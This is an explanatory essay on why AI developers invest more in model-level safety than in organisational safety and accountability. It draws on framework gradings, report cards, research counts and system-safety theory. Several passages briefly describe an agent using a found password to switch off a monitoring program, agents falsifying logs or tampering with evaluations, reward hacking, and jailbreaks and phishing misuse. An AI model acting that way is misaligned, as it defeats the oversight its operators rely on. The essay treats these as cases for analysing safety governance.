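# Why AI development teams concentrate on model-level safety and underinvest in organisational safety and accountability

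## What are model-level safety and organisational safety?

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, whether through accidents or deliberate misuse. Model-level safety is work that changes or measures the behaviour of the AI model itself, such as training it to refuse certain requests, testing it for dangerous abilities, or measuring how often it misbehaves. Organisational safety consists of the roles, rules, resources and habits by which a company notices danger, decides what to do about it and learns from it. For example, a company can settle who may stop a release, make sure that an engineer's worry reaches that person, and review what went wrong last time.

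It helps to distinguish four layers, which are the model, the software around it, the setting in which people use it, and the company, because people often treat the software and the setting as part of the model.

### The model, the system, the deployment and the organisation

A model is the part of an AI system that learns from data. It consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, that a computer uses to turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Hardly anyone uses the weights directly. A company adds software around them, including a system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation), filters on what goes in and comes out, and sometimes a search tool or a memory. The model and this software together make up the system. Deployment means making the system available for particular uses to particular people, who may be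 the company's own staff. The organisation is the company that makes the decisions about the model, the system and its deployment.

| Layer | Typical safety measures |
|---|---|
| Model | Alignment training, which pushes the model towards the behaviour its developers intend; removing hazardous material from the training data; red teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour |
| System | Filters that block dangerous requests or answers; instructions in the system prompt; limits on the tools the model can use |
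| Deployment | Release to vetted users first; rules on permitted uses; monitoring of real conversations for misuse |
| Organisation | A named person who can stop a release; a channel for warnings from staff; a review after each serious incident |

System-level safety means the protections built around a deployed model, such as filters, access limits and monitoring.

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, sells the same underlying model under two names, according to its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and anyone can use it. Organisations that do beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. When Anthropic launched the earlier Fable 5 in June 2026, it explained that such safeguards are classifiers, separate AI systems that watch for misuse and keep the main model from responding.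 If someone asks for help with breaking into a computer, a less capable model answers instead. Anthropic tuned the classifiers cautiously, knowing that they would also catch some harmless requests, and reported that they were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions.

Whether a test result for one product applies to the other depends on which layer was tested, the model or the safeguards around it. Anthropic ran its automated test for misaligned behaviour, such as deception, on Mythos 5 and inferred that Fable 5 would behave similarly because the model is the same. That inference would fail for hacking, because classifiers restrict Fable users' access to the model's hacking skills, and Anthropic lifted those classifiers for the cyberdefenders who use Mythos.

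Much smaller differences can matter too. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose outside inspection of AI companies. They point out that switching on a new tool, relaxing a filter or changing which requests go to which model can materially alter the risk without changing the model itself. They call this configuration drift, and it can make a sound test result out of date.

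A company can often choose whether to fix a safety problem in the model or in the product that uses it. In its documentation for Mythos 5, Anthropic described safety issues that it had largely dealt with by updating the system prompt of claude.ai, its own chat service, and that it planned to address in the training of later models. A new prompt can go live quickly, but it protects only the users of claude.ai, because a company that builds its own product on the model writes its own prompt.

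The four layers are a convenience, and other writers divide the subject differently. Brundage and colleagues treat models and systems as one category, computing hardware as another and governance as a third. In governance they include a company's decision-making, incident response and safety culture, and how clearly it assigns responsibility. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, a research and litigation centre at Columbia University, lists data sets, models, organisational processes and the training of professionals as places to intervene. Writers also disagree about whether a model can be safe apart from any system or use.

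### Accountability and the route of a warning

Accountability often serves as a loose word for good conduct. Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), gave it a narrower sense that has become standard. He was writing about the European Union, but the definition carries over to companies without much strain. Accountability, for Bovens, is a relationship with these parts:

- an actor, a person or an organisation, whose conduct is in question;
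- a forum, meaning a specific person or body to whom the actor must answer, such as a superior, a court or an audit office;
- an explanation, in which the actor is obliged to inform the forum and justify the conduct;
- a judgement, which the forum reaches after it has had the chance to ask questions;
- a consequence, which the actor may face as a result.

The consequence only has to be possible. Bovens chose "consequence" over "sanction" because some forums, such as ombudsmen, often cannot punish anyone and still get results. A consequence can be a fine or a ruined reputation. The forum doesn't have to impose it, since an audit office may expose waste and leave parliament to act. The forum also doesn't have to be the actor's boss; it can be a court, for example.

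Under this definition, transparency helps but is not enough for accountability. A developer that publishes its test results is transparent, but it becomes accountable for them when someone in particular can question it about the results, judge its answers and impose consequences. Bovens also distinguishes accountability from consultation. Asking the public for its views before a launch may be wise, but accountability concerns what the actor has already done.

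A decision right is the recognised authority to take a given decision in a company, such as stopping a test or delaying a release. It differs from both the ability to act and the role of giving advice. An engineer may have the password that halts a test, for example, without knowing whether she is allowed to use it. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, separates advice from decision rights in its safety framework, the usual name for a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group judges how much risk remains, recommends safeguards and advises on deployment. The company's leadership holds the decision right and can approve or reject the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees those decisions.

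Anthropic's equivalent document is its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the policy requires additional approval if the company decides to go ahead partly because of low marginal risk, meaning that its model adds little to the danger other companies' models already pose. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board, must both approve such a decision.

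An escalation path is the defined route a warning takes from whoever notices a problem to whoever has the right to decide what to do about it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, describes one. The company may learn of a possible incident from automated monitoring, an employee, a customer's support ticket, a regulator or the press. Staff then work out whether it counts as a safety incident, how severe it is and which teams need to know. Response teams contain it and look for the root cause. The company then makes longer-term repairs, checks whether the law requires a report to the authorities and, if needed, holds a retrospective to record what it has learned.

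Such a path can exist on paper and still convey few warnings. One reason is the normalisation of deviance, in which people gradually come to accept warning signs as normal, and pay less attention to them, because no disaster followed the earlier ones.

### Who does what

AI companies divide the work differently, but they have much the same groups of staff. Researchers train the models and usually develop the alignment methods. Product teams turn the models into commercial products and plan their launch. Safety staff, who may work within the research group or separately from it, test for dangerous abilities, build safeguards and write up their findings.

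The security team protects the weights, the customers' data and the computers. This work directly affects safety because, as Brundage and colleagues note, a thief who has the weights can run the model without any of the company's filters. Lawyers work out what the company has to report and draft the product's terms of use. Senior executives normally decide whether a major release goes ahead.

The board of directors sits above them and can usually appoint and dismiss the chief executive. Some boards have a safety committee. The OpenAI Foundation's committee, chaired by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, oversees safety and security practices across OpenAI, including its commercial arm.

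External evaluators are people or bodies outside the company that assess its models or safety practices, such as the UK government's AI Security Institute. When Anthropic invited outsiders to attack Fable 5's safeguards, participants in a public bounty scheme found no universal jailbreak (a general method of getting past the safeguards) in more than 1,000 hours, but the Institute made progress towards one in a brief first round of testing.

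Brundage and colleagues distinguish several kinds of work that outsiders can do. An evaluation measures or analyses some property of a model, a system or the organisation that runs it. Verification confirms a specific claim, such as how much computing power a company used in training. In an audit, a qualified party systematically examines a company's activities, records, technologies and claims to assure others that the claims are accurate or that the company meets a standard. Evaluator independence is the degree to which an evaluator is free of the company it assesses, in selection, payment, scope, access and publication.

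All these roles differ in a company that builds on someone else's model. The developer trains the model, and the deployer puts it into a product or service. A frontier laboratory is a developer near the leading edge, and it usually deploys its models too. Brundage and colleagues define "near" as no more than a year behind the best systems on a broad range of tests. They also count a company as a developer if it significantly extends what a frontier model can do, for example by training it further.

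A bank or retailer that rents a model is only a deployer. It can write the system prompt, add filters, choose which customers see the product and switch it off. It typically cannot retrain the model or look inside it. The laboratory that developed the model can do both, but it knows far less about the deployer's customers and their goals. Brundage and colleagues confine their proposal to developers, who control the basic nature of the model, and add that an audit of a deployer would be fully credible only if someone had also audited the underlying model or system.

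### An example: the support chatbot

Suppose a company sells gas heaters and runs a support chatbot on a model rented from a frontier laboratory. A customer writes that her heater keeps switching off. The chatbot replies that the safety sensor is probably faulty and tells her how to bypass it. But the sensor is working, the flue is blocked, and carbon monoxide is collecting in the room.

Two weeks earlier, a support agent who reads a sample of the chatbot's conversations had seen it give another customer the same advice. She filed a ticket under "wrong answers", but nobody with authority over the chatbot reads those tickets.

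The laboratory could fix the model by training it not to help people at home disable safety devices, and by adding questions of that sort to its tests. Every deployer that adopts the new version would benefit, including companies that have never heard of the heater. But the heater company has to adopt that version first, and the training may not cover other kinds of danger. For example, the chatbot might still tell someone to run the heater overnight in a closed bedroom. The agent's ticket would also remain unaddressed.

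The heater company can make a system fix itself, perhaps by the next morning. It adds a line to the system prompt and a filter that catches any answer about sensors, flues or gas valves and refers the customer to a technician. Its chatbot then stops, or nearly stops, giving this advice. Another retailer's chatbot may still give it, because the model has not changed. The filter will also miss wordings its author did not foresee. If it sends too many harmless questions to the technicians, somebody will want to loosen it, and nothing in the filter requires that person to ask a heating engineer first.

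The company could also restrict the chatbot to invoices and deliveries. That would remove most of the danger, but also most of the usefulness, and some customers with a cold house would still ask it about the heater. The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay compares this to the situation of carmakers, who must account for failures from "ordinary abuse" of a vehicle even where the contract forbids it.

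For an organisational fix, the company gives the head of customer service the authority to switch the chatbot off, and gives support agents a way to reach her within the hour. It also agrees with the laboratory that each will pass on reports of dangerous answers. If this had been in place, the chatbot could have gone offline two weeks earlier and the customer would have spoken to a technician. The arrangement can also catch dangers that nobody has thought of, provided somebody notices them. But it doesn't change the chatbot's advice, so the first customer will still get the wrong answer, and that conversation may not be in the agent's sample. The head of customer service may also wrongly decide that a warning can wait until Monday.

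Another question is who answers for the advice. The head of customer service may have to explain to her chief executive why the chatbot stayed on, and she may lose her job over it. A court may ask the heater company the same question and award damages. The laboratory may have to explain its testing to the heater company, which can take its business elsewhere. Each case has an actor, a forum and a possible consequence. If the heater company only posts a statement of regret on its website, there is no forum, because the company has not explained itself to anyone in particular.

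## Do AI companies really neglect the organisational side?

AI companies do not publish how they divide their safety spending, so outsiders cannot compare the cost of training and testing models with the cost of escalation paths, audits or risk officers. They rely instead on indirect evidence, such as gradings of the companies' published policies, report cards by expert panels and counts of research papers. This evidence suggests that most companies have weak organisational safety, at least on paper. It is much less clear that organisational safety is weaker than model-level safety, because the companies' published plans for testing and restraining their models also score badly.

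Models are easier to measure than organisations, which is part of the difficulty. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) launched an index of how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. It combines four public tests with one of Artificial Analysis' own, which checks whether models still refuse when users try common tricks to get round refusals. Anyone with access to a model can run tests like these, but an outsider needs documents, interviews or the developer's cooperation to grade its escalation path.

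### Twelve safety frameworks, graded

The most detailed grading comes from SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) grades the frameworks of twelve companies that had promised at the international AI Seoul Summit in 2024 to publish one. Six other companies made the same promise and did not keep it, so the sample probably makes the industry look better than it is.

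The graders used 65 criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four groups of equal weight:

- risk identification, or which dangers the company looks for;
- risk analysis, or how much risk it will accept and which test results would make it act;
- risk treatment, which covers security for the model's weights, safeguards against misuse, measures against losing control of a model, and repeated testing;
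- risk governance, which covers who decides, who can challenge the decision, audits, board oversight, culture and transparency.

A company scores 0% on a criterion if its framework doesn't mention the matter, 50% if it gives decent information with important gaps, and 100% if its approach is exemplary. A firm promise scores higher than a statement that the company "may consider" something.

The median score for governance was 20%, compared with 21% for treatment, 17% for analysis and 16% for identification. If companies neglected the organisation in particular, governance should have scored lowest. Six of the twelve companies scored higher on governance than on treatment, and the other six scored lower. Small differences between governance and the other scores may not mean much, because one researcher gave the initial governance scores and another gave the rest, although two colleagues then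 reviewed them all.

The four groups also don't separate model-level work from organisational work. Protecting the weights from theft, for example, counts as risk treatment, but much of that work is controlling what staff can access. Risk identification and treatment both include noticing new kinds of danger, which is an organisational task. Nine of the twelve scored 10% or lower on having a process for spotting such dangers after a model's release.

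The individual criteria are more informative. On risk culture, meaning whether staff attend to risk in their daily work, eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or lower. Nvidia, the chipmaker, scored highest at 75%. It said it builds risk awareness into the daily work of engineers and product managers, and interviews engineering teams about early warning signs.

In the score table, seven companies scored 10% or lower on speak-up culture, meaning whether staff can safely report a concern, although the accompanying text counts eight. Anthropic and G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, each scored 90% for promising anonymous reporting. Anthropic also promised to protect people from retaliation for reporting concerns, and to give them a route to the board if their complaint is about the officer who would normally receive it. OpenAI scored 25% because its framework mentioned a whistleblower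 policy but included no promise not to retaliate.

These low marks hardly affect the totals. Culture makes up a tenth of the governance score and speaking up is a third of that, so a company with no provision for worried staff loses about three points on governance and less than one point overall. Someone who thinks warnings from staff are among the main ways to prevent accidents would give speaking up more weight, and the governance scores would then be lower.

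But parts of model-level safety are about as weak. The median score for measures against losing control of a model is 6%, compared with 5% for speak-up culture. No company scored above 40% on safeguards against misuse. OpenAI scored 90% for explaining how its testers draw out a model's full abilities, but five companies scored 0% on that criterion. Seven companies scored 10% or lower on committing to a regular schedule of tests.

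### Officers, committees and drills

Some companies have clearly thought about organisational safety, and they are the best evidence against the claim that AI companies neglect it. Ten of the twelve companies scored 50% or higher on having a protocol for deciding whether to develop or release a model. Microsoft delegates risk decisions to designated senior executives. Nvidia holds regular safety drills. G42 has a management committee for AI risk that includes its general counsel and its head of technology risk.

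Anthropic's framework provided for a Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive who approves decisions to train or deploy models and ensures that safety work has enough resources. (The graders used the May 2025 version, which Anthropic has since replaced.) Board committees oversee risk decisions at OpenAI and the South Korean internet company Naver. OpenAI's board can also reverse decisions by the company's leadership.

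These arrangements are exceptions, though. The median score was 0% both for having an executive risk officer and for having a management risk committee. Seven companies scored 0% on internal audit, in which staff who are independent of a team check its work. Some of the good examples are also less impressive than they first appear. Anthropic promised outside reviews about once a year, but only of whether it had followed its procedures, not whether the procedures work. G42's high marks call for some caution because SaferAI helped write the company's framework, as Stelling and colleagues disclose.

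The larger problem is that a company may do more or less than it has written in its framework. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, scored only 12% on governance. An earlier version of its framework named three internal councils, and a later version replaced them with the phrase "appropriate governance function", but the councils may still be operating. By contrast, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, committed in its framework to share its safety test results, then released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them.

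### A report card on conduct

One way round this is to grade what companies do as well as what they promise. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, had seven experts grade nine companies from A to F in six areas for its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The experts considered research papers, news reports, test results and policies up to 3 June 2026, along with the companies' answers to a survey. Five of the nine companies completed the survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not respond.

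Five companies appear in both gradings. The table compares their governance results with their results on each grading's closest measure of model-level work.

| Company | Risk treatment (Stelling and colleagues) | Risk governance (Stelling and colleagues) | Risk assessment (Future of Life Institute) | Governance and accountability (Future of Life Institute) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 41% | 49% | C+ | B |
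| OpenAI | 38% | 35% | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | 27% | 12% | C+ | C- |
| Meta | 20% | 15% | D+ | D+ |
| xAI | 5% | 16% | D- | F |

Google DeepMind fits the premise well, since it does clearly worse on governance in both gradings. OpenAI fits it slightly. Anthropic shows the reverse, and its governance is the best of the five in both gradings. Across all nine companies, the experts graded governance below risk assessment at three, above it at two and level with it at four. The weakest area was existential safety, which concerns whether a company can keep very advanced AI under control, and no company got more than a D+ for it. Much of that work is research on models, so this result counts against the idea that companies handle model safety well and neglect only the organisational side.

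The two gradings differ most on xAI. It scored 58% for culture based on its framework, second only to Anthropic, with high marks for protecting whistleblowers. But the Future of Life Institute found no evidence that the company had a meaningful safety team. The framework dates from August 2025 and xAI may have changed since, but a good risk culture on paper probably could not make up for having so few people to put it into practice.

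Meta does badly on speaking up in both gradings, for different reasons. Its framework scored 0% because it contained nothing on the subject. The institute's experts thought Meta's separate whistleblowing policy was reasonable but undermined by the company's enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement, a contract that forbids someone from criticising the company. A survey that only recorded whether Meta had a policy would have missed this.

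The experts often advise companies on decision rights. They found it unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a release independently of the executives. They advised OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group. They noted that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger levels. Such a pledge commits a company to act on its test results, and without one it can test its models thoroughly and release them whatever the results.

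The grades are fairly rough, so a difference between a C and a C+ is weak support for an argument. Each expert chose how to weight the evidence, the individual grades are confidential, and only four of the 37 indicators cover governance.

### What company researchers publish

Research papers show what a company's scientists spent some of their time on. For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. The papers dated from January 2020 to March 2025. An AI model helped pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability and sorted them by subject. Of these, 383 came from the companies.

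The companies' safety research increasingly focused on aligning models and testing them before release. The researchers also searched titles and abstracts for words related to risky uses and effects, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. About 4% of all the companies' papers on generative AI matched, but this figure doesn't measure how much of their safety research covered these subjects. Only four papers in the whole collection dealt with moderation and filtering, which are among the main system-level protections.

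This is good evidence that published research focuses more on the model than on the product in use. It is weaker evidence that companies are to blame, because universities did only a little better, with about 6% of their papers on the risky areas. Academics have no product to protect, but they also have much less data on how people use one. Strauss and colleagues point out that companies hold the conversation logs and incident reports such research would need.

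The study is even less informative about organisational safety. Its medicine and misinformation categories concern deployment. The closest category is disclosure, which includes audits, testing standards and the documents that describe a model. It contains seven company papers and fifteen university papers, with shared papers divided in proportion to their authors. That is very few, but a company that improves its escalation path has no particular reason to write a paper about it. Paper counts also don't measure spending, since two people can write a paper on alignment while a large team that handles incidents publishes nothing. The study also excludes system cards, the long reports that companies issue with new models, so it misses some of the work on models as well.

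### What outsiders can check

Documents and papers can both mislead, so it matters how much outsiders can see for themselves. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models studies the large general-purpose models on which other products are built. Its *Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators of how much they disclose. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, according to the accompanying paper, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used in training, and how people use their models after release.

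The two years are not directly comparable because Stanford added indicators, made several existing ones harder to satisfy, and scored some companies for the first time, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. The low level matters more than the drop, because a forum, in Bovens's sense, will struggle to question a developer about the harm a model does if the forum cannot learn how people use the model.

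These disclosures also mostly cover the model and its use. Finding out whether warnings reach the person who can act on them would require examining the company itself, and audits of organisational safety are still uncommon in the AI industry. Without such audits, outsiders cannot tell whether a company works more carefully than its framework suggests or ignores the framework.

All of these measures concern developers. They leave out businesses, such as banks and retailers, that build products on a developer's model, and there is no good reason to assume that these businesses resemble their suppliers. A bank may have a long-established risk department but nobody who understands the chatbot. Strauss and colleagues found little or no published research on how widely or how well such businesses add their own safeguards. A developer's grade also doesn't show whether a business using its model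 has named someone who can switch the product off.

### How much would be enough?

Whether AI companies underinvest in organisational safety depends on how much is enough. One standard is what other dangerous industries do, which the SaferAI grading uses. The best overall score was 34%, so by that standard AI companies do too little of nearly everything. Stelling and colleagues call their benchmark aspirational and accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. The low scores support the claim that companies do too little about organisational safety, but not the claim that they neglect it in favour of model-level safety.

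Another standard is what other AI companies already do, and it probably provides the best evidence for the premise. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company matching the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 75% for governance, 54% for treatment, 47% for identification and 39% for analysis. The median company falls 55 points short of this score on governance, a much larger shortfall than in any other group. The researchers suggest this is because board risk committees, risk officers and internal audits have a long history in banking, aviation and nuclear power, whereas nobody may yet know how to set a measurable limit on the risk from a frontier model. If so, a company can hardly be blamed for not setting such a limit, but it could appoint a risk officer this year.

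Still, 55 points overstates the shortfall. OpenAI scored 90% for its advisory committee and 0% for a risk officer, while Anthropic scored 10% and 75%. The imaginary company has both, though a real one might manage with only one. Some of the top marks also went to companies such as G42 and Naver, which are not at the frontier and may face less pressure to carry out what they have written.

An economist would ask whether a company's next hire would prevent more harm by working on alignment or by following up warnings from staff. None of these gradings measures that. Answering the question would require records of actual failures, with enough detail to show whether a better model or a better decision would have prevented each one.

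Even complete financial accounts would not show whether AI companies neglect organisational safety, because spending is a poor measure of it. Giving an engineer the right to stop a test costs almost nothing until she uses it and delays a release, whereas testing a frontier model takes staff and computing power from the first day. A company could spend nearly all its safety budget on models and still be well organised for safety, or pay for a large risk department whose advice its executives are free to ignore.

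## Can safety be a property of a model?

How much a company can improve safety by working on its models depends on whether a model can be safe by itself. In *AI safety is not a model property*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argued that it mostly cannot. They thought the opposite assumption was so common in the AI community that hardly anyone stated it, and that it led companies to spend heavily on red teaming their models before release.

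### The argument from missing context

Their argument starts from the fact that the same output can be harmless or harmful, depending on who uses it and for what. Few people dispute this. Participants in a US National Science Foundation workshop agreed on it, according to the *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025). The report gives the example of a robot spilling water, which matters less in a laboratory than in the home of someone who needs care.

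A model often lacks the facts it would need to tell whether a request is harmful, because a person who wants to misuse it can leave them out. However well its developer trains it, the model will then either help some criminals or turn away many honest people. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that, with a few exceptions, nobody can properly ask or answer a question about a model's safety without specifying a context. Yet *Safe for Whom?* (2025) points out that most safety evaluations still test isolated prompts and responses, without considering the user or the product.

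One of their examples is biology. Most of what a would-be bioterrorist needs to ask is ordinary synthetic biology, so a model that could never help one would have to refuse all bioengineering requests. Another is disinformation, where a propagandist can ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context afterwards. For this example, they cite social media research which found that true but misleading content increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false content did.

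The essay is mainly about misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor think the argument applies less strongly to accidents, bias and reward hacking (when a model earns a high score without doing what its developers wanted). They also accept some exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which models should refuse to make because they are harmful whatever anyone does with them. They originally listed sexual images of adults who had not consented as another exception, but withdrew it after a reader's comment, because a model can't tell whether someone has consented. They added that many developers sensibly block all nudes, but that blocking all emails would be hard to justify.

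This correction is only a footnote, but it is a substantial concession. If a blanket refusal can be worthwhile, a model can prevent some misuse without knowing the context. Whether a refusal is worthwhile depends on how much harmless work it would block. That loss is probably acceptable for nudes but clearly not for emails, and a narrow set of laboratory techniques would fall somewhere in between.

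Narayanan and Kapoor make four recommendations:

- Defences against misuse should sit mainly outside the model, at the places where attackers use its output.
- Developers and policymakers should assess a model's marginal risk, comparing it with other tools as well as with existing models.
- Red teams should stop asking whether anyone can misuse a model, since the answer is always yes. They should find out how far it extends what attackers can do, so that defenders get early warning.
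- Outsiders should lead this red teaming.

The last recommendation is based on developers' incentives. If a developer's testers find that a model gives out dangerous information, the developer can train it to stop and avoid bad press. But if they find that they can build a powerful hacking system around the model, the developer may be unable to prevent others from doing the same, and would have to admit that it was releasing the model anyway. The developer therefore has an incentive not to test for this.

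### The case for working on the model

In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen O'Keefe (2024) replied that it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model and sometimes on the system or its setting. He thought choosing between them took skill and that blanket statements against either were unhelpful.

Narayanan and Kapoor's claim is weaker than its title suggests, and they say themselves that aligning and red teaming models is not useless. They ask whether anyone can tell from the model alone that it is safe, while O'Keefe asks where safety work is useful. Both can be right, just as good brakes don't make a journey safe but the factory is still the best place to fix bad ones.

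The best case for working on the model is partly that one repair can help every company that uses it, as with the heater chatbot. Shubhendra Pal Singhal (2026) points out in *The Conscience Fallacy* that a systematic flaw in a model also reaches every deployment at once unless something downstream catches it. Reliability engineers call this a common-mode failure. Singhal counts it as a danger of relying on the model's judgement, but it is also a reason to repair the model, because thousands of separate deployers are unlikely to find and patch the same flaw.

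Email scanners and similar defences protect outsiders from what a developer's customers do with its model. But a developer may use a new model internally before selling it, or never sell it. If the model could do serious damage from inside the company, the developer needs some assurance about its behaviour before anyone switches it on.

### Two tests: a phishing email and an agent at work

Narayanan and Kapoor found in small tests that models could write persuasive phishing emails, tailored to the recipient from public information. Suppose a user asks for a friendly email that reminds a colleague of a project deadline and asks her to open the attached schedule. Even if the user is phishing, the text is an ordinary email, because the malicious part is in the attachment, which the model never receives.

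Training can teach the model to refuse a user who announces a fraud, but a careful fraudster won't announce it. The company's monitoring is more likely to catch the fraud, because hundreds of requests from one account for such emails to strangers are much stronger evidence than any single request. Analysts can also review the requests after a real attack, when the attack itself may be evidence of what the user intended. The recipient's email scanner can inspect the attachment itself. Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore right about this example, and better alignment would change little.

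Agents, models that carry out tasks by using tools, complicate the example. An agent that designs the fake login page, writes the email and sends it has access to most of the plan, so its developer could train it to stop. But the attacker can respond by splitting the work between several accounts or models.

Access to the context doesn't guarantee a good decision either. *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks* (2026) tested 12 models on situations in which new information made a normally safe action harmful. Models that did well in the original situations did not always adapt, and this brittleness was 17.4 percentage points greater on safety tasks than on common-sense tasks. In many failures, the model had correctly predicted the consequences. This is a fault in the models that better training may well reduce.

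Suppose a developer runs an unreleased model as a coding agent on its own network. An engineer asks the agent to restart a stalled training job. The agent finds a colleague's password in a configuration file and could use it to switch off a monitoring program that is blocking the job.

This example is about as strong a case for model-level safety as there is, and an argument about deceptive users barely applies because nobody is hiding the context. The agent has access to the instruction, the file and the monitor, and whether it uses the password depends largely on how its developer trained it. The same tendency may appear in other tasks and, after release, on customers' networks. Testers can look for it before the agent gets any real access, although an artificial test may not predict what happens on a real network.

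But the damage still depends on the model's surroundings. If the agent had been given a more restricted account, it couldn't have read the file. If the monitor alerts someone when it stops running, the problem may last only minutes, provided that person has the authority to halt an agent that a research team relies on.

In *AI Safety Is a Category Error* (2026), Jeffrey Snover, a fellow at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, imagines the opposite extreme, a system that can output only "HotDog" or "Not HotDog". The system can do nothing else, however capable the model inside it is, so the safety comes from how the engineer built the system. A coding agent would be useless if it could give only two answers, so its developer has to depend much more on the model's behaviour.

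### Safety as control over a whole process

System safety is a branch of engineering that grew out of aerospace work in the 1950s. Nancy Leveson of MIT gave it much of its modern form in *Engineering a Safer World*. She defines safety as freedom from losses that a system's stakeholders find unacceptable. Engineers pursue it by eliminating or controlling hazards, which are system states that can lead to such losses.

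Safety in this sense differs from reliability. Leveson (2026), in *Safety-III*, gives the example of a gun that is equally reliable in an empty desert and a crowded shopping mall, but safe to fire only in the desert. Roel Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, argues that people who work on AI safety confuse safety with reliability. A system can be safe even if one of its components is unreliable, as when an AI model gets a weather forecast wrong but pilots have been trained to cope with sudden changes. Reliable components can also make a system dangerous, as when someone uses accurate facial recognition to persecute people.

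Not every example offered for this view supports it. *Beyond Safe Models* (Terren, 2025) describes a hiring tool that marked candidates down for having attended women's colleges, and attributes this to biased past decisions and poor oversight, not technical failure. But the model had learned the bias, so a good test of the model could have found it. Terren's other example supports the view better. A social media recommender can amplify misinformation by doing exactly what its builders intended, which is to keep people engaged.

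Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, applies Leveson's idea of a controller to AI. A controller is whatever keeps a process within safe limits, and it can be a person, a program or an institution. It needs four things:

- a goal, including the safety limits it must enforce;
- a means of action, so that it can change the state of the process;
- observation, so that it can find out what state the process is in;
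- a model of the process, here meaning an adequate picture of how the process behaves.

Accidents often happen because the controller misunderstands the process being controlled. Take the security team that oversees the coding agent. Its goal might be that no agent uses credentials it wasn't given. The team can monitor the agent through the logs and close its account. But if the team believes that the agent only edits code, it won't look for a login under a colleague's name. Red teaming could have corrected that belief. In this scheme, testing a model gives the people who control it a more accurate understanding of it, rather than certifying that it is safe.

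Dobbe also uses the four conditions to explain the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud, partly on the basis of an automated risk classification. The system used illegitimate inputs to inform decisions, didn't represent how a false accusation would affect a family, and had no safeguards against false accusations. With a more accurate classifier, the authorities would have accused fewer innocent people, but better accuracy wouldn't have given those still accused a way to contest the accusation.

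Engineers use a procedure called System-Theoretic Process Analysis to look for such gaps before an accident. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies it to AI that escapes human control. Analysts identify the hazards, map who or what controls each part of the system, look for control actions that would be unsafe, and work out why someone might take them.

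AI strains this approach because a capable agent, unlike most machines, might interfere with the people who control it. *Engineering a safer world*, a 2026 essay named after Leveson's book, points out that such an agent might falsify its logs or tamper with its own evaluations. How well the company can observe the model then depends partly on the model's own behaviour, which is another argument for alignment work.

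The other difficulty is that developers discover many of a frontier model's capabilities only after training, as *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) observes. Engineers traditionally decide what a component should do first, and then check that it does it. Dobbe concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron, and that many safety-critical settings would do better with simpler models. That may be good advice for a hospital, but it does little to help a company that has already trained a general-purpose model.

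Some dangers are also common to many applications. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) uses "upstream" for work on dangers such as a model's ability to evade human control, and "downstream" for the traditional assessment of a system in its context of use. Leveson's theory allows for both, since she writes that engineers must still understand the individual components and control their behaviour as well as their interactions.

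### From the model to the company

In *Why We Need to Think Bigger in AI Policy (Literally)*, Miles Brundage (2025) argues for assessing the safety of AI companies as well as their models and systems. He notes that people who judged AI safety had already moved from models to systems, because filters, tools and account limits affect what a product can do. He wants them to ask less often whether a particular model is safe and more often, "Will OpenAI or Anthropic cause catastrophic risks?"

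The easiest way to defend a model as safe is to argue that it isn't capable enough to do anything very dangerous, which Brundage calls the inability argument. This argument is getting harder to make as models become more capable. Narayanan and Kapoor partly relied on it when they discussed biological weapons, stressing that the information was already online and the laboratory work was the hard part. Once a model can help with that work, safety depends on its safeguards, which are no use if someone steals the weights. The risk of theft depends partly on company practices, such as how promptly it patches its software and whether employees can open work accounts on personal phones. These practices affect all the company's models, and testing a model won't reveal them.

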